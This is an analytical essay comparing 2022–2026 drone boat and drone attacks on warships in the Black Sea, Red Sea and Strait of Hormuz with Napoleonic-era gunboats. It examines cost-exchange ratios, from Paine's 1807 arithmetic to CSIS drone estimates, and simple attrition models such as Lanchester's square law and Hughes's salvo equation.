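As far as published accounts show, people steered and coordinated all the boats in these three attacks. The groups were closer to a gunboat flotilla than to a swarm, though newspapers called them swarms.

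### Earlier and later attacks in the Black Sea

Ukraine's first big raid with drone boats, on Sevastopol in October 2022, did much less damage. Independent analysts thought that six to eight boats took part, that the Russians destroyed at least two, and that at least three exploded against ships. *Naval News*, a trade publication, later concluded that neither the *Admiral Makarov* nor the minesweeper had been badly damaged, although the frigate did not return to active duty until the following August.

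The next attacks were even less successful. By Russian counts, Ukraine sent 14 drone boats against the Sevastopol base and two intelligence ships in four attacks between March and June 2023, and no ship sank.

The *Sergey Kotov* provides the best comparison, much as the *Alban* did for gunboats, because drone boats attacked it repeatedly. The Russian defence ministry reported attacks by two boats in July 2023, three in August and five in September, when the Ukrainians claimed to have damaged the ship. If the Russian counts are right, ten boats in three attacks failed to sink the ship before a fourth attack sank it in March 2024. Ukraine may have sent more boats the fourth time, its operators may have improved, or the Russian crew may have been unlucky, but nobody outside the two navies seems to know.

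After March 2024 Russia kept most of its larger ships in port, and for two years Ukrainian drone boats mainly sank smaller craft, such as the tug *Saturn* in June 2024. In August 2025 Russia sank the Ukrainian ship *Simferopol* with a single drone boat. In December 2025 Ukraine's security service claimed that an underwater drone had crippled a submarine at its berth in Novorossiysk, but Russia denied any damage.

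The attack on the *Admiral Essen* in April 2026 mattered more because the ship was a true frigate and one of those that fired cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. According to damage assessments, it suffered serious internal damage and could no longer launch those missiles. It had not sunk but was out of action.

Drone boats then started sinking larger ships again. Zoria (2026), in *The drone boat type that sank Russian patrol ship Izumrud now has*, credits a Ukrainian type called the Sargan 3000 with sinking the Izumrud in July. By November, according to the Ukrainian navy, the same type had beaten two Russian drone boats at sea. Small craft are thus fighting each other again, as they did at Gibraltar in 1782.

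The corvette *Merkury* is the most important loss since the *Ivanovets*. It entered service in 2023, displaced over 2,000 tonnes and carried rapid-firing guns and modern anti-aircraft missiles, so it was far better armed for defence than any of the three ships that sank in early 2024. President Zelensky said that seven drone boats took part and that the Russians tried to fight them off (Rannou, 2026, *'No safe routes'*). The attackers also struck a cargo ship, the *Angara*, so probably fewer than seven boats attacked the *Merkury*.

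Rannou placed the attack off the Libyan coast, and his newspaper could not assess the damage at press time. But Global News' *Ukrainian drones hit Russian warship at Libyan port, Zelenskyy says* (2026) put the ship in harbour, and later accounts say it capsized at a berth in Benghazi. The location matters because a docked ship is as immobile as a becalmed one. The attack was also more than a thousand kilometres from Ukraine. In the same month, according to Mukhina's *With no huge fleet of its own, Ukraine is now sinking Russia's* (2026), Ukrainian drones hit Russian ships as far away as the Gulf of Finland.

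### The Red Sea

The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, began firing drones and missiles at Israel and at merchant ships in late 2023. The Pentagon had counted 174 attacks on American warships by March 2025.

That number probably includes many cases in which the target was uncertain. On 13 December 2023, for example, the crew of the American destroyer *Mason* shot down a drone that came towards the ship as it went to help a tanker. Correll (2023), in *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time this*, quotes a defence official who called this self-defence but did not say whether the *Mason* was the target, and a drone on its way to a tanker would have looked much the same.

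European ships were under fire too. That December, the French frigate *Languedoc* shot down two drones flying straight at it. The British destroyer *Diamond* shot down seven in one night in January 2024, during the attack that included 18 drones.

No American or European warship is known to have been hit before the Houthis and the United States agreed in May 2025 to stop attacking each other, but several had narrow escapes. In January 2024 a cruise missile came within about a mile of the American destroyer *Gravely* before the crew destroyed it with the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun meant as the last line of defence. On 9 March 2024 the Danish frigate *Iver Huitfeldt* shot down four drones, but a fault stopped it from firing its missiles for up to half an hour, and about half of the 76-millimetre shells it fired exploded soon after leaving the gun.

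Crews were also at risk from friendly fire. In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* mistakenly fired two missiles at an American drone, but neither hit it. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a fighter from the carrier it was escorting, a few hours after fighting off drones and missiles. Both fliers survived. A mass attack can therefore lead a defender to destroy its own expensive aircraft even if no drone or missile gets through, though an attacker can't rely on this.

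The attackers never arrived at a very high rate. On 9 March 2024, the busiest day in the table, American and allied forces shot down at least 28 drones between 4:00 and 8:20 a.m., an average of about one every nine minutes, shared among several ships and aircraft. Some drones surely came in clusters, but a defender with that much time is far from saturated.

The Houthis also had drone boats, but few got near a warship. One blew up in January 2024 a couple of miles from American naval and merchant ships. That June another hit the merchant ship *Tutor*, which later sank. The *Tutor* had no naval guns, and its loss suggests that the boats were effective when they reached a target.

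In January 2017, before this campaign, the Houthis hit the stern of the Saudi frigate *Al Madinah* off the Yemeni coast with a boat full of explosives. The attack killed two sailors, although the frigate got back to port. The Saudis first described it as a suicide attack, but American naval officers later concluded that someone had steered the boat remotely.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire began in April, but within a week the United States began blockading Iranian ports. Most of the attacks on American warships listed in the table took place during that ceasefire or after a second truce collapsed in July.

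Iran came closest to the old gunboat attack on 4 May, when the American navy tried to bring stranded merchant ships out. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said Iran attacked ships under American protection with cruise missiles, drones and small boats. The destroyers *Truxtun* and *Mason* got through, and the Americans sank six of the boats, according to Quartz (2026), which drew on Associated Press and CBS News reports. The figure is seven in other accounts.

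Three days later Iran tried again, sending missiles, drones and small boats at three destroyers on their way out to the Gulf of Oman. CENTCOM (2026), the American command for the Middle East, reported no hits, but Iran's top military command claimed "significant damage" to the ships.

In June, Iran said it had fired missiles and drones as a warning at American warships in the Gulf of Oman, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran claims it fired missiles, drones at US Navy vessels in Gulf*. If these were warning shots, their failure to hit anything is not evidence of a good defence. On 10 June, Iranian state media again reported an attack on American ships near the strait, and the American military said none had been struck (Pitas, 2026, *US military says none of its warships struck in Strait of Hormuz*).

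The sharpest disagreement came in September. On the 5th, CENTCOM said a carrier and a destroyer had evaded several ballistic missiles, and American forces attacked three Iranian tankers in response. *US hits 3 Iranian tankers after IRGC fires missiles at Navy warships* (Ben Ari, 2026) gives the American account of that day.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which run most of its missiles and small boats, then claimed to have hit and significantly damaged two destroyers with ballistic missiles, giving the hull numbers of the *Delbert D. Black* and the *John Paul Jones*. Naval Today's *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers* (2026) reported both this claim and CENTCOM's account, in which Iran fired twice in two days at one warship, which evaded both attacks. Naval Today's *US denies Iranian claims of strikes on two navy destroyers* (2026) reported that CENTCOM explicitly denied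 the Iranian claim in a statement the next day.

The American version is more likely. Iran gave no details of the damage, and serious damage to a destroyer would be hard to conceal. The ship has a crew of about 300 with families at home, and it would eventually have to enter a port where anyone could photograph it. The Houthis made similar claims in 2024 about the carrier *Eisenhower*, and its captain responded by posting cheerful pictures from on board. Lighter damage would be easier to conceal, so the American denials are weaker evidence against it.

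Iran also claimed in September to have hit a Saildrone, a ten-metre uncrewed American boat that monitors the sea with cameras and radar. The American military had not commented when Naval Today's *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports* (2026) appeared. If the claim is true, the hit was Iran's only success against the American navy that month.

The destroyer *Spruance* destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its year-long 2026 deployment, which ended in November (Bahtic, 2026, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*). In November 2024, the Houthis had launched the same number of weapons, eight drones and eight missiles, at the *Spruance* and one other ship during a single passage through the Bab el-Mandeb. Other ships in its group may have been busier in 2026, but the *Spruance* does not seem to have come near running out of ammunition.

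Iran's cheap craft were more useful for finding targets and laying mines. After American attacks damaged its coastal radars, Iran put unarmed spotters in small boats. On 6 October American forces destroyed a dhow, a traditional wooden trading boat, that CENTCOM accused of spotting for attacks on American warships, according to *U.S. Forces Destroy Iranian-Linked Dhow Accused of Targeting Navy Ships* (Schuler, 2026). Iran was also using drone boats to lay mines, and American forces destroyed a second one in early December, according to *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists* (Schuler, 2026).

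### Separating the drones from the missiles

Grouping drones and missiles together, as discussions of these wars often do, overstates what drones did in the Black Sea. Russia's largest loss, the cruiser *Moskva*, sank in April 2022 after Ukraine hit it with two anti-ship cruise missiles. Cruise missiles also wrecked the landing ships *Minsk* and *Novocherkassk* and the new corvette *Askold* while they were in port or in a shipyard, and a ballistic missile destroyed the landing ship *Saratov* at a quay. Drone boats did most of their damage to ships at sea, where missiles had hit few large ships other than the *Moskva*.

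In the Gulf, Iran claimed in September that two destroyers had suffered serious damage. If that is true, ballistic missiles did the damage, so it doesn't support the case for small boats or cheap drones. It might even weaken that case, since the small boats Iran sent in May achieved so little.

The effect of each weapon is harder to separate in the Red Sea attacks because the Houthis often fired different weapons together. Drones may have helped the missiles by keeping crews busy, but the *Gravely*'s narrow escape was from a cruise missile.

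### The attacks nobody filmed

Nearly every famous picture of a drone boat attack comes from the attacker. The unit that sent the boats chooses which of their recordings to release, and it has far more reason to publish a sinking than six boats blowing up under machine-gun fire. Because of this selection bias, the attacks people see are not a fair sample of those that took place.

If a unit makes twenty raids, sinks a ship in three of them and publishes films of only those three, its true success rate is 15 percent. But viewers would see the same films if the unit had made only three raids and all three had succeeded.

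Genuine footage of an attack can still mislead. The *Ivan Khurs*, a lightly armed intelligence ship, got home after three drone boats attacked it in May 2023. Russia released a film of a boat exploding under gunfire and claimed to have destroyed all three. Ukraine released a film from a boat that ran right up to the ship's side before the picture cut out. Many people took this as proof of a hit, and the boat may well have hit the ship. But the explosion destroys the camera whether the boat hits or blows up just short, so only a film shot from somewhere else could show which happened.

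Defenders choose what to publish too. Denmark celebrated the *Iver Huitfeldt* for shooting down four drones, and the public learned of the faulty missiles and shells only when a Danish news site published a leaked document a few weeks later. The defence minister said nobody had told him either, and dismissed the head of the armed forces. Russian counts of destroyed drone boats are probably too high for similar reasons.

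A sinking is much harder to hide than damage or a failed attack, because satellites photograph harbours every few days and ships have names and crews. The list of sunk ships is therefore probably close to complete, while lists of damaged ships are less reliable and lists of failed attacks are the least reliable. Nobody can calculate from the public record how often drone boat attacks succeed, but the ships that sank can still be compared with those known to have survived.

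The gunboat record probably has the same gap. The British navy held a court martial when a captain lost his ship, so those losses are documented in detail, but there is little record of flotillas that rowed out and turned back when the wind rose.

### Which ships sank

Drone boats caused all five of the larger Russian losses to cheap craft. The type of weapon may explain more of the difference between the campaigns than anything about the defenders. A drone boat explodes against the hull at the waterline and floods the ship. An aerial drone usually hits higher up, with a smaller charge, and starts a fire. The Houthis and Iran relied mostly on weapons that came by air, so the American record provides more evidence about shooting down drones and missiles than about stopping explosive boats.

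American destroyers are vulnerable to explosions at the waterline. In October 2000 two men brought a small boat full of explosives alongside the *Cole* while it was refuelling in Aden. The blast killed 17 of its crew and nearly sank it. The *Cole* belongs to the same class as the *Mason*, the *Truxtun* and the *Spruance*. But it was stationary, and its crew did not know an attack was coming.

One hit was usually not enough to sink a larger ship. The landing ship *Olenegorsky Gornyak* was apparently hit once and reached port under tow, listing heavily, while the *Caesar Kunikov*, of the same class, sank after several hits. The *Al Madinah* and the *Admiral Makarov* also survived hits. A single boat sank the *Simferopol*, but it was a much smaller vessel. This fits the idea that numbers matter, because a ship that survives the first boat may not survive the third. The *Ivanovets* film suggests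 that early hits help later boats, since the first hits at the stern slowed the ship and made it an easier target.

The ships that sank in 2024 had few weapons suited to stopping small, fast boats at night. But weak armament cannot fully explain their loss. The *Ivan Khurs* was even more lightly armed and survived three boats in daylight, and the *Sergey Kotov* survived ten the year before it sank, with the same guns. The *Merkury* had much better defences and still capsized. It was in a foreign port far from the war, where its crew had less room to manoeuvre and perhaps less warning than at sea.

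Mobility helped warships, but less than it had against gunboats. The *Ivanovets* was under way when the attack began. Unlike a rowed gunboat, a Magura is faster than almost any warship, so a captain at sea can gain time by turning away but probably cannot escape.

The American ships almost always sailed in twos and threes, with aircraft overhead that could spot boats long before they arrived and often sink them. The three Russian ships that sank in early 2024 seem to have been fighting alone, although the drone footage may not have shown escorts that were out of frame. Unlike the *Turbulent*'s companions in 1808, modern escorts can move without wind and fire from much farther away.

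Since 2022, nobody has sent a large group of drone boats at night against a modern destroyer accompanied by escorts and aircraft. The closest case was in May 2026, when Iran sent crewed boats, but it is still not public how many there were or how close any of them got.

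## What each side pays

In July 1807 the pamphleteer Thomas Paine tried to work out how the United States could get the most guns for its money. He argued in *Of the Comparative Powers and Expense of Ships of War* that a warship's only power is its guns, and that it can fire only half of them at once. He therefore compared the cost of putting a gun in a ship with the cost of putting one in a boat.

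Paine had written to the head of a government department in Washington for prices. The reply gave $300,000 for the 44-gun frigate *United States* and about $4,000 for a gunboat for harbours and rivers. For the price of the frigate, the country could have bought 75 gunboats, each with a gun as heavy as any on the largest ships afloat. By Paine's reasoning about broadsides, it could then have fired 75 heavy guns at once instead of 22 lighter ones.

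He repeated the calculation for a 74-gun ship at $500,000 and a 100-gun ship at $700,000, and the boats came out ahead by a similar margin each time. These were not really separate cases, because the official in Washington had estimated both prices from the cost of the *United States*. All three ships come out at roughly $7,000 a gun.

Paine thought most of the saving came from leaving out masts, sails, rigging and everything else above the deck. He pointed out that builders could put together a hundred boats at once on any beach, while the *United States* had taken about three years to build. When nobody needed the boats, they could be stored under a roof, or sunk in mud to keep the wood from cracking. He wanted 500 of them for the whole coast, which would have cost $2 million at his price. He wanted them only for defence close to shore, and accepted that distant expeditions needed ships.

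### Checking the $4,000

Paine's figure for a gunboat was probably a government forecast. In his *Special Message* that February, Jefferson had told Congress that 127 more boats would cost $500,000 to $600,000, or about $3,900 to $4,700 each. Most would be smaller than the 73 the navy had already built or begun, with less room for the crew.

Congress allowed a little more. In April 1806 it voted $250,000 for gunboats and authorized fifty of them. In February 1807, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes, the House backed another $150,000 for thirty. Both sums work out at $5,000 a boat.

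The navy eventually built about 176 gunboats for $1.5 million, according to the Naval Historical Center. That is about $8,500 each, more than twice Paine's figure of $4,000. The average includes the larger boats, so the small ones must have cost less, but $4,000 still looks too low. If the last 103 boats had cost that much, the first 73 would have cost nearly $15,000 each, and those probably included the fifty for which Congress had allowed $5,000 apiece.

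At $8,500 a boat, the price of the frigate *United States* would have bought 35 gunboats. That may be too many for a typical frigate, because the *United States* was unusually expensive. It was one of the first six frigates the navy ordered. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Industrial Base* puts a sister ship, the *Constitution*, at nearly 300 percent over budget, because the country was building its first navy yards at the same time. The Naval Historical Center's editors reckon that the $1.5 million spent on gunboats could have paid for eight to ten frigates, which means one frigate cost the same as 18 to 22 boats.

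Paine's count of the guns was off too. The *United States* was rated at 44 guns but carried about 56, or 28 on each side. Many of the smaller gunboats had only a 12- or 18-pounder, according to Roosevelt's *On the Ocean*, rather than the 32-pounder Paine had in mind. At Paine's price for a frigate, the gunboats' advantage shrinks from 75 guns to 22 to about 35 to 28. If the editors are right about the price, it disappears.

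### The men Paine left out

The $4,000 was the price of a boat "fit to receive the crew and provisions". It did not cover the crew or the provisions.

The gunboats that fought in Delaware Bay in 1813 had 25 men each, which was close to the minimum. Roosevelt cites an 1812 letter in which Captain Hugh Campbell allotted ten men and a boy to a long 32-pounder and five men and a boy to each carronade. A boat with one long gun and two carronades, a common arrangement, needed 23 people, not counting petty officers. The small type of Danish gunboat could have a wartime crew of 41.

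The table shows how many men the boats would have needed for the price of one *United States*.

| Price of a boat | Boats for $300,000 | Men, at 25 a boat | Men, at 41 a boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 (Paine) | 75 | 1,875 | 3,075 |
| $5,000 (Congress) | 60 | 1,500 | 2,460 |
| $8,500 (average actually paid) | 35 | 875 | 1,435 |

The *United States* could carry about 450 men, and the *Chesapeake*, a somewhat smaller American frigate, had 379 when the British captured it in 1813. Paine's 75 boats would have needed at least four times as many men as either frigate. In December 1805 the navy secretary, Robert Smith, asked Congress for 914 seamen and boys for the entire peacetime navy, less than half the number those boats would have needed.

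Men also cost money every year. In January 1806 Smith sent Congress an estimate of what it would cost to keep each ship in service, which the Naval Historical Center reprints:

| Yearly cost | Frigate *United States* | One gunboat | 75 gunboats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $50,965 | $6,441 | $483,075 |
| Food | $31,653 | $3,648 | $273,635 |
| Medicine | $1,000 | $200 | $15,000 |
| Repairs and contingencies | $30,000 | $750 | $56,250 |
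| Total | $113,618 | $11,039 | $827,960 |

The last column is Smith's figure for one boat multiplied by 75. At that rate, the boats would have cost seven times as much to run as the frigate, and running them for one year would have cost nearly three times Paine's estimate of the cost to build them.

This is somewhat unfair to Paine, because Smith was pricing the early gunboats, which had two 32-pounders. To judge by the food bill, each had a crew of about fifty. Halving the crew would roughly halve the cost, but 75 boats would still have been more than three times as expensive to run as the frigate. (Smith left out the marines' pay, which would narrow the gap slightly.)

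Paine had also claimed that gunboats saved even more on repairs than on building. He put a frigate's annual repairs at between a fourteenth and a tenth of its price, and Smith's $30,000 is a tenth. But at $750 a boat, repairs to 75 gunboats would have cost nearly twice as much as the frigate's.

Jefferson had a reasonable answer to most of this: keep most of the boats out of service. In peacetime he would have kept only six or eight afloat, and perhaps three times as many when Europe was at war. The rest would stay in sheds, where they cost almost nothing. The boats afloat would carry only enough men to sail them, and in an emergency sailors and militia from the port would fill the other places.

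The plan depended on men turning up to crew the gunboats. At Norfolk in 1813 many did not, so the cheap gunboats had to borrow men from the expensive frigate *Constellation*.

Uncrewed weapons change Paine's calculation most by removing the crew. A navy can store a drone in a warehouse for years without paying or feeding anyone to man it, as Jefferson wanted to do with his gunboats, and it doesn't have to find 25 brave men for it when war starts. People still have to launch and steer each drone boat, but they work far from the target and can do it again the next night. On the other side, an American destroyer still has a crew of about 300.

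In exchange, the attacker has to keep buying weapons, because a one-way attack drone can be used only once. The Danish gunboats that took the *Tickler* could have fought again the next day.

### What a drone costs, and what a hit costs

Nobody outside Russia and Iran knows exactly what a Shahed-type drone costs. *Counter-UAS*, a 2026 survey of drone defences by the trade magazine *Inside Unmanned Systems*, gives a range of $20,000 to $50,000 but notes that some analysts think the Russian version costs more. A British analyst who took apart a captured drone in 2022 estimated nearly $80,000.

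Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defence officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, puts the cost of a destroyer at $2.5 billion. By Paine's method, that would buy about 71,000 drones at $35,000 each. This figure leaves out the cost of launchers and the people who run them, much as Paine left out the crews, and doesn't account for drones that never reach a target.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has tried to allow for these. Its *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* uses the Ukrainian air force's social media reports, which the researcher Petro Ivaniuk compiled. They cover more than 19,000 Russian missiles and drones from September 2022 to December 2024, including over 14,700 one-way attack drones. About 90 percent of the drones were shot down or otherwise failed to reach their targets.

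CSIS priced each drone at $35,000, halfway between the lowest estimate and the $50,000 that Ukrainian journalists often used. The rest is a division:

cost per target hit = price of one weapon ÷ share that get through

Russia's drones cost $35,000 each and one in ten got through Ukraine's defenses, so Russia paid about $350,000 for each target it hit with them. The best of its missiles, probably the air-launched Kh-22, got through nearly 95 percent of the time but cost around $1 million per target, about three times as much.

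The cost per target depends heavily on the drone's price and the interception rate. At $20,000 a drone it falls to $200,000, and at $80,000 it rises to $800,000, which is close to the figure for the missile. If the Ukrainians had stopped 95 percent of the drones instead of 90, the cost would have doubled. The Ukrainian air force supplied the interception count and had some reason to report a high one. Many of the drones counted were also cheap decoys, which the data did not separate from the real ones, so Russia may have paid less than CSIS calculated.

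A drone also carries a much smaller payload than a missile. CSIS puts the Shahed's at 110 pounds and the Kh-22's at about 2,200. Per pound delivered, the drone cost roughly $3,200 and the missile about $450. Whether the drone was a bargain depends on the target, since its payload can wreck a transformer but probably won't sink a destroyer. But the drones helped Russia even when they missed, by keeping air defence crews busy and opening gaps for missiles.

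Nearly all of these targets were on land and could not move. A drone that flies to preset coordinates is much less likely to hit a moving ship, so the 10 percent figure is probably far too high for a warship at sea. The campaign was still a cheap way to bombard a country. At CSIS's price, all 14,700 drones cost Russia about $515 million, roughly a fifth of the price of one American destroyer.

### Four ways to count the cost

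A "cost-exchange ratio" is one side's spending divided by the other's, but people use the phrase for at least four different calculations, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same fight.

Suppose 20 Shahed-type drones attack an American destroyer, and the ship fires one interceptor at each. At $35,000 per drone, the attack costs $700,000. Each interceptor costs $2 million, roughly the usual estimate for the SM-2, the navy's standard anti-aircraft missile. Other interceptors would change the result. Inside Unmanned Systems gives about $1 million for the AMRAAM and $500,000 for the AIM-9, both of which fighter aircraft carry. Mitchell gives $9 million for the SM-3, but ships use that missile against ballistic missiles, and firing one at a Shahed would make no sense.

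The simplest calculation compares the cost of one weapon with the cost of one interceptor. Here the defender spends $2 million to destroy a $35,000 drone, a ratio of 57 to 1. If the crew fires two missiles at each drone to be safe, the ratio becomes 114 to 1. This is the number that makes headlines, and anyone can check it, but it doesn't account for whether the drone would have hit anything.

The second measure, the one CSIS used, is the attacker's cost per target hit. Each hit on the destroyer would cost $350,000 if one drone in ten got through, and $35 million if only one in a thousand did. No Houthi drone is known to have hit an American warship, so the Houthis' cost per hit can't be calculated.

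A third sum compares the cost of the attack with the value of the ship. In money alone, a $700,000 attack on a $2.5 billion ship is worth trying if it has a better than 1 in 3,600 chance of destroying it. For the defender, a $2 million interceptor is worth firing at a drone if it reduces the chance of losing the ship by more than 1 in 1,250. A Shahed would be more likely to damage a destroyer than sink it, but if repairs came to $100 million, the interceptor would still pay for itself whenever the drone had more than a 1 in 50 chance of hitting. Both sides can therefore be right to spend the money, because the drones are so cheap and the ship is so expensive.

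The fourth measure is what it costs each side to offset one more unit from the other. The American diplomat Paul Nitze proposed it as a test for missile defence in 1985, because if adding a defence costs more than adding the attacker it stops, the other side can keep adding attackers. One more drone costs $35,000, while one more interceptor costs $2 million if the ship has room for it. A modern American destroyer has about 96 launch tubes, and once they are full, the navy needs another ship to carry more interceptors. At $2.5 billion for 96 tubes, each extra tube costs $26 million. Including the interceptor, the navy would then spend about 800 times as much as the attacker. This overstates the navy's disadvantage, because the second destroyer would also add a radar, guns and other capabilities. If a $35,000 guided rocket could stop the drone instead, the two sides would spend about the same.

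| Measure | The sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon against interceptor | $2 million ÷ $35,000 | Defender pays 57 times as much |
| Cost per target hit | $35,000 ÷ share that get through | $350,000 at 1 in 10; $35 million at 1 in 1,000 |
| Attack against the value defended | $2.5 billion ÷ $700,000 | Ship is worth about 3,600 times the attack |
| Offsetting one more unit | ($2 million to $28 million) ÷ $35,000 | Defender pays 57 to 800 times as much |

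The cost of a drone is easy to confuse with the cost of a successful hit. CSIS calculates that firing a $1 million missile at a Shahed loses the defender "over $600,000". That figure makes sense only if CSIS subtracted $350,000, the cost of a successful hit. But the missile destroys a single drone, which cost Russia $35,000, so the defender loses about $965,000 per shot.

The fourth measure is the most useful for a government deciding what kind of navy to build, because it covers what happens when both sides respond, but the third is the only one that matters to a captain with a drone ten miles away.

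### The bill for the Red Sea and the Black Sea

In April 2024 Carlos Del Toro, then secretary of the US Navy, told senators that the navy had fired nearly $1 billion worth of munitions in about six months of fighting in the Middle East. He gave no breakdown, so the sum may include missiles fired at targets in Yemen as well as those that stopped drones. In January 2025 the navy listed what its ships had fired at Houthi weapons over fifteen months: 120 SM-2s, 80 of the larger and more expensive SM-6s, about 20 interceptors of two other kinds, and 160 shells from their main guns.

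The Americans spent far more per shot than the Houthis did. But the $1 billion they spent is less than half the price of a destroyer, and the navy did not lose one. By the third measure the money was well spent, at least if the ships had to be there. Their job was mainly to protect merchant shipping, much of which went round Africa anyway. The Houthis still raised the cost of trade, much as the Danish gunboats had.

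The Black Sea provides better evidence that the damage is worth more than the attackers lost. Ukrainian military intelligence valued the patrol ship *Sergey Kotov* at about $65 million. Common estimates for a Magura V5 drone boat are a little under $300,000. By Russian counts, ten boats had failed in three earlier attacks on the ship. If five more took part in the attack that sank it, Ukraine spent about $4.5 million on all four attacks, and the ship was worth about fourteen times as much.

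The estimate of the ship's value comes from the Ukrainians who sank it, and the calculation leaves out the cost of reconnaissance and of developing the boats. But even if the *Sergey Kotov* was worth half as much and the attacks cost three times as much, Ukraine still spent less than Russia lost. The failed attacks added relatively little to the cost because each boat was so cheap.

### Attacks that never come

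In an article for the Modern War Institute, Mitchell objects to this way of comparing costs. He was responding to Admiral Brad Cooper, who had announced that the United States had "flipped the cost curve" on drones. Mitchell agrees that firing a Patriot missile at a $500 drone makes no sense, but he worries that people will start to judge all air defence by the price of what it shoots down. He thinks they should compare the interceptor's price with the loss it prevents.

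He cites October 2024, when Iran launched about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in one night. If a tenth of them had reached Israeli cities, about twenty 750-kilogram warheads would have exploded there. Nothing cheap can stop a ballistic missile, so Israel needed expensive interceptors regardless of what the Iranian missiles cost.

Mitchell also argues that air defence deters attacks. An enemy that expects to lose its bombers keeps them at home and uses longer-range weapons, which are usually more expensive. Cost-exchange ratios don't count the attacks this prevents. Air-defence missiles can also do things that cheaper weapons cannot. He cites a Ukrainian Patriot crew that shot down a Russian A-50 radar aircraft worth $350 million. (He dates this to 2022, but Ukraine had no Patriots until 2023, and Russia lost the aircraft in January 2024.) A new Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million,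 so that exchange heavily favours the defender, but the same missile costs over a hundred times as much as a Shahed.

The argument about prevented losses is sound and underlies the third measure. The deterrence argument is harder to test. If no bombers come, the air defences may have deterred them, or the enemy may have had no bombers to send, as was more or less true of the Houthis. The deterrence argument also mainly supports owning expensive interceptors. It gives a navy no reason to use them on drones if something cheaper would work, and Mitchell himself wants more cheap defences alongside the expensive ones.

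The main difficulty is that budgets and missile stocks run out, so each shot can be worth its price even when the defender can't afford the whole series. Protecting a $2.5 billion destroyer justifies firing a $2 million missile at the first drone and, by the same reasoning, at the fiftieth. But the ship has a fixed number of missiles, and one fired at a drone today won't be available against a ballistic missile tomorrow. The value of an interceptor therefore depends on what the ship could no longer stop without it. That value may be close to the purchase price when the ship has plenty left, but it could be much higher when only a few remain, and an attacker can raise it by sending drones that have almost no chance of hitting anything.

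Something similar happened on land in 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran. The United Arab Emirates tracked 689 drones and shot down 645 of them, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. This was excellent protection, with nearly 94 percent of the drones destroyed. But CSIS puts American production of the AIM-9X missile at 137 a month, so replacing 645 of them would take almost five months.

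## How many attackers it takes to overwhelm a ship

The cost of a hit depends on how many attackers get past the defence. The second premise of the case for small craft, that a ship can destroy only a limited number of them in the time it has, is true, but that number is harder to establish. Gunboats and drones need different calculations because a gunboat keeps firing until it is sunk, while a one-way drone strikes only once.

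### Gunboats that keep firing

Suppose N gunboats surround a becalmed ship. A simple model of the fight needs three more numbers:

- k is the number of boats the ship sinks per minute.
- h is the number of hits each surviving boat scores per minute.
- S is the ship's staying power, in hits.

If the ship sinks boats at a steady rate, the last one goes down after N/k minutes. The number of boats falls evenly from N to zero over that time, so on average N/2 of them are firing. Multiplying the average number of boats by the minutes and by the hits per minute gives the total:

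total hits = h × N/2 × N/k = hN²/(2k)

The ship loses if that total reaches S. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the number of boats needed:

N = √(2kS/h)

As an invented example, suppose the ship sinks a boat every five minutes (k = 0.2), each boat hits the ship every ten minutes (h = 0.1), and the ship can take 60 hits. Then 2 × 0.2 × 60 ÷ 0.1 is 240, and its square root is about 15.5, so the attacker needs 16 boats.

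| Boats | Hits they could score before all of them sank | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | Ship sinks all 8 in 40 minutes |
| 16 | 64 | Ship out of action after 60 minutes; 12 boats lost |
| 32 | 256 | Ship out of action after 20 minutes; 4 boats lost |

The larger flotilla loses fewer boats because it finishes the fight before the ship can sink many of them. Splitting a flotilla therefore weakens it. If the 16 boats attack in two groups of eight, one after the other, they score 32 hits in total, and the ship sinks them all.

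### Lanchester's square law

The N² in the formula comes from the same reasoning as Lanchester's square law, which the British engineer F. W. Lanchester developed during the First World War. Under this law, a force's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A force of 1,000 can destroy 500 equally effective opponents and still have 866 left, which is the square root of 1,000² − 500².

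An American naval lieutenant, J. V. Chase, had derived equations of this kind for warships in 1902. Unlike Lanchester, he included the number of hits each ship could take. Wayne Hughes, a retired navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, recounts in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (1992) that the navy kept Chase's paper secret until 1972.

Chase's equations put the number of gunboats needed to overwhelm one ship at √(kS/h), which is the formula above without the 2. With the same invented values, the attacker needs 11 boats instead of 16. The answers differ because Chase treated a half-damaged ship as firing at half its original rate, while the simpler model has the ship firing at full strength until the sixtieth hit. Real ships were probably somewhere in between, as the *Seagull* lost its guns a few at a time.

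Chase asked whether a navy should build one ship or two from a given weight of materials. By his equations, one big ship could match two small ones only if it was twice as strong in both attack and defence. He thought a ship twice the size might well carry twice the guns, but he doubted it would be twice as hard to put out of action, partly because it would be easier to hit. This is a better argument for small craft than Paine's, which counted only the guns. By the same rule, a frigate fighting 16 gunboats alone has to be 16 times as strong as one gunboat in both attack and defence to match them.

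The square law holds only if everyone can fire at any enemy, gunners switch quickly to a new target when they sink the old one, and the fight goes on to the end. The last condition often failed with real gunboats. The *Africa* sank at most two boats in nearly four hours, so k was nearer 0.01 than 0.2, and darkness ended the fight while almost all the boats were still firing. A breeze ended the *Junon*'s fight in much the same way. When boats hardly ever sink, doubling their number only doubles the damage they do in the time available.

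### Drones that strike once

Gunfire wears a ship down over time, but missiles and carrier aircraft arrive in bursts. Galvin (1991), a naval officer, pointed out that this makes finding the enemy first as important as shooting. A weaker fleet can win if it delivers its whole burst before the other side fires, as the Americans did at Midway in 1942.

Hughes developed a separate equation for fights of this kind, the salvo model:

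ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Number of attacking ships |
| α | Accurate missiles that each attacking ship fires in one salvo |
| B | Number of defending ships |
| b₃ | Accurate missiles that each defending ship can destroy |
| b₁ | Staying power: hits needed to put one defending ship out of action |
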